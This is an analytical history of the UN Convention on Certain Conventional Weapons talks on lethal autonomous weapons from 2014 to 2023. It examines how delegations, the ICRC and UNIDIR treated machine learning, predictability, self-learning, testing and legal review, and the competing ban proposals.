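# Machine learning, predictability and self-learning systems in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

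## The forum, the technical concerns and the expert panels, 2014 to 2017

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. It consists of a framework convention and five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. Parties can add protocols on new subjects, which made the CCW a natural place to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, counted 125 parties to the treaty in 2017. They take decisions by consensus. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, explained for the Carnegie Council that one objecting state can therefore block a decision, or even a mandate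 to hold talks, whereas the UN General Assembly decides by majority.

In November 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on LAWS. Three such meetings took place in Geneva, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016, at which invited specialists opened the thematic sessions and delegations responded. Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France chaired the first and Ambassador Michael Biontino of Germany the other two. States negotiated nothing at these meetings, and each chair reported on his own responsibility, so the reports bound no state. Delegations at the 2016 meeting did agree by consensus on recommendations for further work. In December 2016, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the treaty's Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, to meet for ten days in 2017. The sessions planned for April and August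 did not take place because of a lack of money, which SIPRI attributed to unpaid contributions and a UN rule that states pay for a meeting in advance. The GGE first met on 13 November 2017.

### Four technical concerns

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its camera could feed an image classifier, a neural network that gives each picture a score for each of several labels, and the munition could dive when the score for "armoured vehicle" passes 0.95. Engineers feed the network labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, until the scores fit the labels, without anyone writing down what an armoured vehicle looks like.

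This weapon raises four concerns. The first is unpredictable behaviour. Whoever launches it knows the area and the threshold, but not what will drive through in the next hour or how the network will score a tractor with a long boom at dusk. The second is opacity. If the munition hits the tractor, investigators may recover the picture and the score of 0.97, but they can't find in the weights a reason that a commander or a court could check. The third is dependence on training data. A network that learned from desert exercises may do badly in snow, or may have learned to rely on track marks that happened to accompany the tanks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made the general point to the GGE a little later, arguing that machines lack any grasp of meaning or context and so make mistakes that a human never would (ICRC, 2019). The fourth is change after deployment, in which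 the munition keeps adjusting its weights based on what its camera picks up in the field.

Only some machine learning raises that last worry. Engineers can train a classifier once and then freeze it, so that in practice the same picture gets the same score today and next year. A self-learning system keeps updating, so a weapon that attacks in its sixth week differs somewhat from the one that passed the tests. (A maker who retrains the network at the factory and sends out new versions is an intermediate case, because each version is frozen and can be tested before release.) If a fixed classifier labels *n* independent test pictures without an error, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so 3,000 clean results support a rate under one in a thousand. That figure holds only for the tested weights and for pictures from the same conditions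 as the test. If the weights change, testers must, strictly, start the count again. Many of the later disputes, from the 2019 guiding principle on risk assessment onwards, depend on this difference between frozen and self-learning systems.

But freezing a model does not make the weapon predictable. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do, and with what effects, in given conditions of use. It differs from reliability, which is how consistently the system performs its intended function without failure. An old mortar shell with a known dud rate of one in twenty is unreliable but fairly predictable. The loitering munition might fly, film and classify without a fault on every sortie and get 99 pictures in 100 right, and its operator might still be unable to foresee which picture it will get wrong.

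### 2014: Arkin, Sharkey and the meaning of "predictable"

Predictability was on the agenda from the first afternoon. The questions for the opening technical session included the levels of "autonomy and predictability in robotics" (CCW, 2014). The fullest account of the session is Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014). Wareham had a stake in the debate because she coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban, but she also reports the views of the ban's opponents. Her report condenses long talks into a few lines.

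Raja Chatila, of the French research organisation CNRS, broke autonomy down into collecting sensor data, interpreting it, making a decision and acting. Each can be simple or complex, which is why he called autonomy a relative notion. He also told delegates that complex tasks in changing situations need a real-time understanding that was "not achievable in the near future". That period has now passed, and driverless taxis do a version of this in city traffic, although they don't face opponents trying to fool their sensors in order to survive, as a weapon would in combat.

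Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned delegates against anthropomorphizing machines, saying that they respond to inputs and do not make "decisions". The US delegation similarly said that people set the criteria and the machine matches inputs against them. This accurately describes a missile that homes on a particular radar frequency, but it fits an image classifier badly, because the classifier learns its working criterion for "armoured vehicle" in training, and the people responsible for it could not write that criterion down.

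France thought it too early for a definition but suggested elements of one. Its delegation said that autonomy implies a lack of human supervision, actions that nobody can predict, and a capacity to adapt to a changing environment, and that the weapons of concern would use artificial intelligence with self-learning abilities. On this view, unpredictability is part of what makes a weapon autonomous, and a classifier that no longer learns might fall outside the subject.

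Two roboticists who had been arguing for years, Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield, then debated each other. Arkin called the human being "the weakest point in the kill chain". He argued that robots could be faster and smarter and, if developed properly, could behave more ethically than soldiers and save civilian lives. He considered a ban premature but supported a moratorium while states worked out definitions and whether the humanitarian benefits were real. He also opposed deploying any such weapon that could not comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Sharkey replied that decades of funded research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants. He said there was also no quantitative way to weigh military advantage against civilian deaths, a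 judgment the law leaves to an experienced commander. He added that computer systems are unreliable and open to interference, that nobody knows what happens when rival devices meet, and that nobody can determine how such a weapon will behave in unforeseen circumstances against an enemy who adapts.

Arkin and Sharkey were closer on policy than the billing of "pros and cons" suggests, since both made compliance with the law a condition. They disagreed mainly about what would demonstrate compliance. Arkin compared the machine's error rate with the soldier's, and a machine could have the lower rate on average. Sharkey's last point would still hold, because an average over foreseen conditions gives no assurance about unforeseen ones, which an enemy has every reason to create. Sharkey was therefore asking for predictability as well as the evidence of reliability that Arkin's case requires. Wareham's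 account of the exchange doesn't mention training data or opacity.

The lawyers ran into the same ambiguity the next day. Marco Sassòli, of the University of Geneva, called predictability imperative but added that every weapon can malfunction, a point about reliability. France asked him what "predictable" means and how predictable autonomous weapons are. The ICRC asked how anyone could adequately test or verify a weapon whose likely effects were unpredictable. Israel, in contrast to France, argued that such weapons might comply with the law better than soldiers because they would be more predictable and unemotional. It also proposed simplifying the problem by limiting a system to a specific territory, target type or task. Both delegations can be right, because a munition that may attack only ships, in one stretch of sea, for one hour, is easier to predict than a frightened conscript, while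 a system that adapts without such limits is harder to predict.

Simon-Michel's report as chair gave more prominence to the human role. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, noted in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* that he had recorded many delegations as finding "meaningful human control" a useful notion for addressing autonomy. That phrase, which referred to the human role in targeting that states wanted to keep, dominated the next two meetings.

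### 2015: deep learning and Ireland's question

In April 2015 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, spoke to the delegates about deep learning. Mark Gubrud, who attended for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of these weapons, reported the talk in The New Atlantis (2015). Russell said that neural networks had matched humans at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, with cycle times of milliseconds, and surpassed them at controlling aircraft in flight. He expected physics, not AI, to set the limits on autonomous weapons, and he urged delegates to ask where an arms race would end instead of whether the next model was acceptable.

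The thousand categories are now outdated, since current models can describe a photograph without a fixed list of labels. The same progress has overtaken a claim that the British delegation made that week. Wareham (2015) recorded in the next *Report on Activities* that Britain read out ten questions its targeting staff ask to validate a target, and said that a robot able to answer them would need programming "beyond current technology and beyond even that envisaged for the future". AI is now routinely used to answer questions about a scene. Britain also argued that the process rests fundamentally on human judgment. This progress does not affect that argument, which concerns who ought to judge.

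Russell also held that defining autonomy is straightforward and that inspectors should be able to examine software or hardware and tell whether it allows meaningful human control. The second claim is partly true of the loitering munition. An inspector could find out whether the software waits for a person to approve the dive, but could not tell from the weights what the classifier will do with a tractor at dusk.

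Scharre, back for a second year, described a source of unpredictability that does not depend on learning. States will keep their algorithms secret, so no state will know how an opponent's systems will react to its own. Even two systems that no longer learn could produce a spiral like the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading briefly wiped out almost a tenth of the Dow Jones index. Gubrud had been using that example to warn of the same danger. Scharre suggested that states negotiate "rules of the road" and firebreaks, but Gubrud objected that such talks might end up legalising the weapons.

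On the Tuesday morning, Darren Ansell of the University of Central Lancashire listed ways software can fail: false or missing requirements, incorrect algorithms or code, inadequate testing, unexpected use, and vulnerability to cyber attack. Any of these could cause unintended deaths. His list comes from conventional software engineering and mostly concerns reliability. The first item is harder to apply to an image classifier, because training images take the place of written requirements and gaps in them are hard to spot. Frédéric Vanderhaegen of the University of Valenciennes spoke about instability arising from "dissonance" in a system.

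In the discussion afterwards, Ireland asked whether these systems could learn something that led to unintended consequences from the weapon, and whether the machine's learning was "itself dangerous". Wareham records no answer from the panel. A useful answer would have had to start by separating two processes that delegates both called learning. Russell's recognition networks learned before anyone used them, whereas Ireland seems to have had in mind a weapon that learns in the field, which France had also described in 2014.

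France by now found "meaningful human control" too vague and suggested that predictability might be "an interesting path for us to go down". The Netherlands pointed out that predictability is already part of many legal reviews, in which states check whether a weapon is lawful before adopting it. Switzerland made the most concrete proposal, that states should test an autonomous weapon enough to ensure that it acts predictably, as designed and within the law, and otherwise not field it. Such testing works for a classifier that no longer learns, at least under the conditions tested. Biontino closed the week with a 27-page report in his personal capacity.

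### 2016: Wallach on why learning defeats testing

The April 2016 programme from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2016), listed "predictability", "autonomy" and "critical functions" as concepts to refine for a working definition of LAWS. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, was one of the four speakers on the panel on that definition. His talk is the most careful treatment of learning from the informal meetings.

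Wallach (2016) argued in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that reliability, the standard by which engineers had always judged weapons, no longer suffices for computers with growing autonomy and learning capabilities. He proposed a second standard, predictability, which means that within the task limits of the design "the anticipated behavior will be realized, yielding the intended result". Predictability comes in degrees, which one could in theory express as a probability. The words "yielding the intended result" make reliability part of the definition. A mortar shell with a known dud rate of one in twenty behaves as its crew anticipates, but it does not always yield the intended result.

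He then argued that autonomous systems are complex adaptive systems, which occasionally act in unexpected ways and can show behaviour that is hard or impossible to explain. They fail through human error, design flaws, misjudged odds, rare events that nobody had considered, and "normal accidents" in which nobody does anything wrong. He said that only exhaustive testing can show whether such a system will behave unpredictably, and that this is very costly or impossible. (A grey picture of only 100 by 100 pixels can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms.) Every repair and every new feature requires another round of testing. Learning makes testing harder still, because it can change the algorithm that processes the information as well as the information itself. "Retesting dynamic systems that are constantly learning is impossible," he told the delegates.

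He concluded that deploying systems that can alter their own programming would be foolhardy. Because risk is the probability of a bad event times its consequences, he wanted an outright ban on autonomous systems that could launch nuclear weapons. He also favoured a broad prohibition on LAWS, with perhaps a few exceptions.

Wallach's point about constant learning is strong, and later progress in AI has not weakened it, because a more capable model still has to face inputs that no tester tried. But it supports less than the broad prohibition he drew from it. His own examples of machine learning were the program that had just beaten a champion at Go and networks that label photographs, both of which learned before they were used. He also said that learning would be essential for even modest situational awareness, which seems to mean that the weapon needs the very thing that makes it untestable.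 A frozen model avoids this problem because it keeps what it learned in training and does not change while it is being tested. The remaining objection to a frozen model is the weaker claim that testing is never exhaustive. That is true of much military software already in service, and Wallach needed his premise about complex adaptive systems to show that autonomy makes it intolerable.

The meeting did not settle on a working definition. Just Security (2016) noted that the open issues were the same ones an observer had listed after the first meeting two years earlier: definitions, human control, accountability and weapons review. Biontino presented his report that September on the premise that fully autonomous weapon systems did not yet exist, according to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*.

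### November 2017: the first GGE session

The GGE opened with a technology panel on the afternoon of 13 November. Ray Acheson, who supports a ban, reported on the talks for Reaching Critical Will. The panel's main warning, according to Acheson's *Confronting reality* (2017), was that states were nearly able to engineer autonomous weapons but could not code them with the human judgments, norms and laws needed to control their behaviour or ensure they complied with the law.

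Only part of that statement has held up. It describes programmers writing norms into software, but AI developers instead trained language models on text, from which the models absorbed a great deal about law and custom. These models can now discuss a targeting rule at length, so it is no longer true that software cannot represent such norms. This ability does not show that a weapon would apply them correctly to a blurred picture in two seconds, and it depends on training data and opaque weights.

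Acheson (2017) noted in *Losing control* that the speakers on the next day's military panel were generally more enthusiastic about the weapons' usefulness than the technologists had been. At the end of the week, the group adopted a report and annexed the chair's summary of the discussions. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* lists among the main conclusions the legal points that IHL applies fully to all weapons systems and that states remain responsible for deploying new weapons in armed conflict. Both points apply equally to a frozen classifier and to one that keeps learning. The parties had still not agreed on an answer to Ireland's question.

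## Risk assessment and systems that change themselves, 2018 to 2019

### China's five characteristics

When the GGE met again in April 2018, China submitted a position paper that included learning in its definition of LAWS. According to the forum post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the paper listed five essential features. The weapon carries a large enough charge to kill, performs its whole task without human intervention or control, cannot be stopped once activated, and kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets. The fifth feature, which China called "evolution", is that the device learns by itself as it interacts with its environment and expands its functions and capabilities beyond what people expected.

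France had suggested self-learning as an element of a definition in 2014. China's definition was much stricter, because a weapon must have all five features to count as a LAWS. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, called the description very narrow. An anti-personnel mine acts without a person, hits whoever steps on it and often cannot be switched off, but it does not qualify because it learns nothing. Delegates that year also heard about an anti-tank artillery shell, in service for fifteen years, whose crew choose only the target area. Its two munitions scan a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, and nobody can call them back. The shell falls outside China's definition because it looks for particular targets and never changes. Even a self-learning version of the loitering munition would fall outside the definition if its operator could abort the dive, so a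 maker could exempt almost any weapon by adding an off switch. The requirement of indiscriminate killing narrows the definition further, since IHL already forbids indiscriminate attacks and few armies would want a weapon capable of nothing else.

There is still a serious case for a narrow definition, because a broad one would include weapons that states already rely on. The ICRC, whose definition covers any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, cited a SIPRI survey that had found 49 such weapons, used mainly to defend ships, bases and territory against incoming projectiles. The states that own them are unlikely to give them up, and the CCW needs those states' consent. In 2016 China had pointed to the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a model. It bans lasers designed to blind people, but not range-finders or other military lasers. By the same reasoning, states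 could start with a weapon that nobody would defend, and a fair candidate is one that cannot be stopped and develops beyond its makers' expectations.

China's conduct made critics doubt that it wanted the ban to restrain anything. Lawfare noted that the 2018 paper no longer contained the support for a binding protocol that China had expressed in 2016. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation called for a protocol against the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which Wareham reported would not cover their development or production. On the same day, as CNAS pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. China's definition makes the contest compatible with the proposed ban, because a swarm with a recall command is not a LAWS.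 Pytlak (2018), in *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*, recorded that a small group of states believed autonomous weapons did not exist, which was probably true under China's definition. In 2022, China used the same five features to describe weapons that states might ban.

Other delegations raised concerns about learning but did not make it a condition. Some said a machine able to learn and evolve might redefine its targets. Others said a system must not be able to repurpose itself automatically and repeatedly. In its consensus *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), the UN GGE on LAWS noted only that self-learning and self-evolution "have to be further studied". It described self-learning as learning "without externally-fed training data", which specifies where the data come from but not when the learning happens. A network that learned without outside data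 in a factory simulator and was then frozen would therefore seem to qualify, while a munition that headquarters kept updating with new labelled pictures during a war would not, even though only the munition would change after its tests.

### Guiding principle (g)

The same report contained ten "possible guiding principles". Item (f) calls on states to assess risks and take steps to reduce them throughout the "cycle" in which they design, develop, test and deploy emerging technologies "in any weapons systems". This wording covers classifiers that no longer learn as well as those that still do, and even weapons that are not autonomous.

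In August 2019 the GGE recommended that the parties adopt the list of eleven principles and, as SIPRI recorded, drop the word "possible". The parties did so in November. Article 36 (2019), a campaign group named after the treaty provision on weapons reviews, pointed out that a year's work had added only one paragraph, (c), on human-machine interaction. The principle on risk moved from (f) to (g) but was otherwise unchanged. France and Germany meanwhile presented the principles as a political declaration.

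The principle does not spell out what a state should do at each stage. For the loitering munition, designers would ask what could make the classifier mistake a tractor for a target, and whether to let the weights change in the field. Developers would check which seasons and landscapes are missing from the training pictures. Testers would look for conditions in which the classifier fails, including deliberate deception. Before deployment, commanders would limit the area and duration of use based on the testers' findings. The United States described the purpose similarly in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), arguing that risk assessments let a state weigh benefits against risks and make adjustments as research proceeds, and help commanders and operators understand a weapon's limitations and likely effects.

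The principle sets no level of risk at which a state has to stop. It prescribes no method, so one state could run thousands of trials while another relied on an engineer's opinion, and both could say they had complied. States do not have to publish their assessments or repeat them when a weapon changes, although the word "cycle" suggests that they should repeat them. The principle is not binding. HCSS (2025), a research centre in The Hague, still treated the normative significance of such principles as an open question when states were considering whether to refer to some of them in a new instrument.

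The GGE developed the idea in its 2019 report. Paragraph 23(a) lists unintended engagements and loss of control of the system among the risks to consider, and 23(b) covers mitigation. A dive onto the tractor would be an unintended engagement. Loss of control plainly covers a munition that ignores the abort command, and it could be read to cover one whose learning has changed it from what its operators approved. The United States wanted the GGE to build on both paragraphs by listing more risks and remedies. Russia tried to reuse 23(a) in the 2026 drafting. But a list of risks gives states no way to decide how much of each risk is too much. Acheson (2019), in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*, called the report's content disappointing after a final meeting that ran until 03:08.

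Learning remained one of the unsettled points. Ljupco Jivan Gjorgjinski, who chaired the 2019 session, summarized these points in an addendum to the UN GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). Some delegations said that self-learning, and the unpredictability that comes with it, could pose new challenges for weapons reviews. Others raised biased training data and the "black box nature" of machine learning. When Gjorgjinski asked which characteristics mattered for the law, delegations mentioned self-learning and evolution, which they explained as a system's ability to redefine its missions or objectives independently.

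### The ICRC on ordinary failures

In June 2018 the ICRC brought together independent specialists in robotics and AI, including Chatila, and it published its conclusions as *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (ICRC, 2019). The ICRC called the idea of a system that resets its own goals speculative, given the understanding of the technology at the time. It wrote that learning systems might well perform a task unpredictably but would not suddenly take up a completely different one. If that is right, both China's "evolution" and the delegations' talk of redefined missions drew attention away from the more likely problem of a weapon that keeps its mission but carries it out badly.

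The argument distinguishes a narrow sense of predictability, knowing the process by which a system works, from a broad sense, knowing what will result from using it. A landmine that always explodes under a certain weight is reliable and perfectly predictable in the narrow sense, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. The ICRC held that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable in the broad sense, because its surroundings trigger the attack. Limits on task, area and time reduce this unpredictability. Machine learning also makes the process unpredictable, because the developer does not know what the network has learned, and limits on use do not remove that problem.

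A gunner can predict where shells will land without understanding ballistics, as long as conditions resemble those the firing tables were based on. In other conditions, people need to understand the process to work out what will happen, and with an opaque classifier that understanding is mostly missing.

The ICRC also distinguished training before deployment from learning in use, which delegates had been conflating since 2015. It noted that most civilian developers stop training before deployment because combining the two leads to more errors and failures. As an example of learning in use, it cited a chatbot that was expressing extremist views soon after its public release.

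But most of its examples of failure involve image classifiers that need not learn anything in use. A classifier might call a cat a football. One trained on pictures of cats on chairs might recognize cats only on chairs, or label a picture of a chair as a cat. Researchers had put small stickers on a stop sign and made a recognition system read it as a speed limit. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had printed a plastic turtle that a classifier took for a rifle. In 2018 a self-driving car failed to identify a pedestrian crossing the road, did not brake, and killed her. Gautam Shroff of Tata Consultancy Services had told the GGE in August 2018 that otherwise accurate deep learning systems can make glaring errors with high confidence, so a threshold of 0.95 on the loitering munition's classifier would not stop an error that scores 0.97.

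These examples reflect the technology of their time. General-purpose models can now describe whole scenes and explain why a cat on a chair is not a chair. When the ICRC wrote, self-driving cars were still being tested, generally with a driver ready to take over, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers. The ICRC's statement that machines have no understanding of meaning or context is therefore much harder to defend as a general claim. However, a small munition may have to run a far smaller network and produce a result in a fraction of a second. Deception also remains a problem at higher accuracy, because an enemy deliberately searches for images that the network still gets wrong.

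The ICRC concluded that machine learning raised doubts about whether such software could ever lawfully control the selection and attack of targets. It also doubted that anyone could lawfully use autonomous weapons in general except in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", and it urged states to agree on limits and on the human control required. That exception leaves room for a tightly confined weapon. The stronger doubt about machine learning rests partly on error rates, which have since improved, and partly on opacity and the limits of testing, which better accuracy does less to resolve.

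### Testing and reviewing a weapon that later changes

The ICRC observed that testers cannot even know what share of the possible outputs they have seen. A sample still supports a limited conclusion, as an example of the author's own, not a delegation's, shows. If the munition's classifier has a true error rate of *p*, the chance that it labels 300 independent test pictures without an error is (1 − *p*)^300. For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is about 4.9 per cent. After an error-free test, testers can therefore have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent, as the 3/*n* rule states. They cannot claim a much lower rate, because a classifier that errs on average once in 200 pictures would pass the same test 22 per cent of the time.

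The pictures must also be independent of each other. 300 frames from one film of one tank are closer to one test than to 300. Even with independent pictures, the result holds only for the conditions sampled.

If the munition updates its weights after the test, testers can still partly rely on the old result by running the old and new versions on the same 300 fresh pictures, taken in the same conditions as before. If the labels always match, the two versions disagree on fewer than about 1 per cent of such pictures, again with 95 per cent confidence. The new version can err only where the old one erred or the two disagree, so its error rate is below about 2 per cent, which is double the old bound even though the testers found no difference. Confidence in this combined figure is only guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent, because either estimate could be wrong.

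If a munition learns while it is circling, nobody has the chance to make this comparison. The munition also learns from whatever its camera sees, and the enemy controls part of that. An army that paints tractors to resemble tanks, or tanks to resemble tractors, therefore helps to train the classifier as well as fooling it at the time.

A legal review has the same weakness, because the reviewers rely on test results. If the weapon keeps learning after the review, the version used will differ from the one the lawyers approved. In *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), the United States described these reviews as an opportunity to consider the risk assessments in principle (g).

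In April 2018, delegations asked whether a self-learning system would need a new review every time it changed itself. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told them in August that deciding when a change to an existing system calls for a review was one of the main challenges. The UN GGE on LAWS agreed that year that states must review a modification "which significantly changes the use of existing weapons systems". This rule clearly covers a drone that is fitted with a missile. But a munition whose model weights have changed as it learned may still target the same vehicles in the same area while making different mistakes. Its use would be the same, so the rule, read literally, would not require a second review.

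Reviewing every update would close that gap, but no legal office could keep up with a system that changes by the minute. A state could freeze the weights and review each new release, but the system could then not learn in the field. Or the state could review the limits on learning instead of a single version, and ask whether the worst classifier those limits allow would still be lawful. Engineers would then have to show that the limits hold even for an opaque network under attack. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports that speakers at the GGE's March 2019 session called weapons reviews necessary but not enough. States were still disputing when to review a modified system during the drafting of 2024 to 2026.

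## Proposals to ban weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated, 2020 to 2023

### What "predictable" and "understandable" mean

France had asked in 2014 what "predictable" means, and delegates still had not agreed on an answer when the GGE met again in September 2020. During that session the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, published *The Black Box, Unlocked* by Arthur Holland Michel. In *Mystery Machines*, a press release for the study, UNIDIR pointed to "significant ambiguity" over both "predictable" and "understandable", and said nobody had made clear how states could measure or enforce a threshold for either.

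Holland Michel distinguished three things that delegates had been calling predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as well in the field as it did in tests. Operational predictability is whether people can foresee its individual actions. The third kind concerns the effects of using it. A loitering munition could consistently match its test record while its operator had no idea which vehicle it would hit next, because operators send such weapons against targets they cannot see. That may not matter much over a valley occupied only by an enemy tank unit, since whatever the munition hits will probably be a tank. Test ranges mostly measure technical predictability, although the law mostly governs effects.

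Understandability is how far a given person can tell why a system does what it does. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) summarizes the finding that neither predictability nor understandability is static or universally measurable, because both vary with the user's abilities and the surroundings. An engineer may understand a weapon's classifier when the soldier who launches the weapon does not. People also need that understanding at different times, from the legal review to the inquiry after an attack, when investigators ask whether the user could reasonably have expected what happened. A proposal to ban weapons that people cannot understand therefore has to specify who must be able to understand them and when.

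In UNIDIR's second study, *Known Unknowns*, Holland Michel (2021) argued that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its makers used to develop and test it. Such data are hard to get in war, where smoke can hide part of a vehicle, a cheap camera can blur the rest, and the enemy can put out decoys. He concluded that failures will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". Commanders can know that a system will sometimes fail, but not when or how.

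Some of UNIDIR's technical statements from that year are out of date. Spazian and colleagues wrote that the best AI systems could perform only narrow tasks under specific conditions, which is no longer true of general-purpose models. The argument about data has held up better, since a more capable model still depends on what its sensors pick up. But calling failures "inevitable" does not show how often they will happen. A better model may fail so rarely in unfamiliar conditions that an army could reasonably accept the risk, provided it has some way of knowing how rare those failures are.

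### What each proposal would forbid

The ICRC had been asking states for limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 without saying whether it wanted law or policy. On 12 May 2021 it called for law. The ICRC (2021) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, limits on most others, and a ban on unpredictable ones, which it defined as weapons "designed or used" so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

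The words "or used" mean that the ban covers the circumstances of a weapon's use as well as its design. A weapon with a frozen classifier whose behaviour testers understand well on desert roads could be lawful there but forbidden in a snowbound town. The ICRC holds that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, so it needed a threshold, but it offered only the word "sufficiently".

The ICRC's background paper gave two reasons why people might be unable to judge whether a weapon is lawful. Machine learning can make its workings opaque, and the weapon can change during use, for example by altering its own targeting parameters. Two years later, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023) said the ban would cover any weapon that learns new targets while it operates, and "perhaps" every autonomous weapon that relies on machine learning. The second group includes weapons with classifiers that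 stop learning before they are deployed, the kind of machine learning an army is most likely to field, so a government could not tell from the proposal whether the ban would cover a few reckless designs or a whole generation of weapons.

Several European states based their proposed ban on human control and command. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023) describes an outline that France and Germany circulated in September 2021 as a set of measures and policies for each state to apply at home. In 2022 the two joined Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a two-tier plan to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They would outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. Whether a weapon's effects can be foreseen is left to the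 regulated tier, which would include a munition that kept learning under an officer's orders. The ban would require its sponsors to give up little, since hardly any generals want weapons outside anyone's command.

China also proposed two classes in 2022. It called systems "unacceptable" if they had all five features from its 2018 paper, including "evolution". "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control and people could suspend them at any time. The test is based mainly on features of the system, and self-learning leads to a ban only in combination with the other four. A munition that attacks only tanks and never learns, but that nobody can recall, fits neither class.

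In March 2022, Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States offered non-binding principles and good practices. A year later they went further in their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), which Poland afterwards co-sponsored. Under Article 1, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to make attacks that would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or to make attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. States may develop only systems whose effects in attacks are "capable of being anticipated and controlled" as the law requires in the circumstances of use.

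That is close to the ICRC's wording, but the six states dropped the requirement that anyone be able to explain the effects. They also wrote that Article 1 is meant to stop systems that cannot comply with IHL "under any circumstances". A munition with predictable effects on the open sea would therefore seem to pass, even if nobody could foresee what it would do in a city. Later articles would cover its use in the city. They require "adequate reliability" for the circumstances and allow a combatant to rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence. Self-learning appears only in an annex, which repeats the GGE's 2018 conclusion that the subject needs more study. The list of things developers should do includes testing, but there is no rule on retesting after the weights change.

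Other states wanted a treaty with procedures for carrying it out. Eleven of them, mostly Latin American, submitted a draft Protocol VI to the CCW in July 2022, and fourteen sponsored the 2023 version. Pakistan tabled its own proposal for an international legal instrument that year. According to Anand and Puscas, the 2022 draft would apply to all emerging technologies in the area of autonomous weapons, so its prohibitions, weapons reviews and rules on risk would cover both frozen and learning systems. Parties would also meet and report on their compliance every year. A word like "sufficiently" sets no numerical threshold, so someone has to interpret it case by case. An annual conference could at least try to do this, whereas the six states' draft articles leave it to each government.

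### Whether a ban would add to existing law

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty protecting victims of war, already restricts weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with a weapon that nobody can aim at a particular military target, and attacks with one whose effects "cannot be limited" in the way the protocol requires. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States, India, Israel and Pakistan have not joined the protocol, but the core of these rules also binds them as customary law.

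Opponents of a new treaty conclude that a specific ban would be redundant, and the ICRC accepts much of their premise that such weapons are already illegal. In its 2021 paper, it wrote that an autonomous weapon whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain in normal use would be inherently indiscriminate, and therefore already illegal. Peter Maurer, then its president, told states that the ICRC wanted new rules to both clarify and supplement existing law. The six states only clarified existing law, and stated in Article 7 that their draft creates no legal obligation.

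The case against a new rule is good when testers know a weapon's error rate. Suppose the munition's classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one, and that its mistakes are independent. If 20 civilian vehicles pass below during its flight, the chance of at least one mistake is about 2 per cent. If 2,000 pass, the chance is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2000). An officer who knew these figures and still launched it over the busy town would struggle to defend the attack under Articles 51 and 57, which already apply without a new treaty.

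The existing rules are weaker when nobody knows a weapon's failure rate, because its weights have changed since the test or the town looks nothing like the training images. Article 57 requires feasible precautions, and lawyers judge a commander by the information available at the time. Spazian and colleagues concluded from *Known Unknowns* that if testing and review gave an army no specific reason to expect a data failure, the army need not have anticipated it, and nobody could reasonably blame it for the harm. They also gave the counterargument that all autonomous systems fail, and that this alone may be grounds for expecting harm. But existing law doesn't settle how much weight a commander must give to a failure that is certain to occur in some form but impossible to describe in advance. The best argument for a specific ban seems to be that it would make not knowing a reason in itself not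 to use the weapon.

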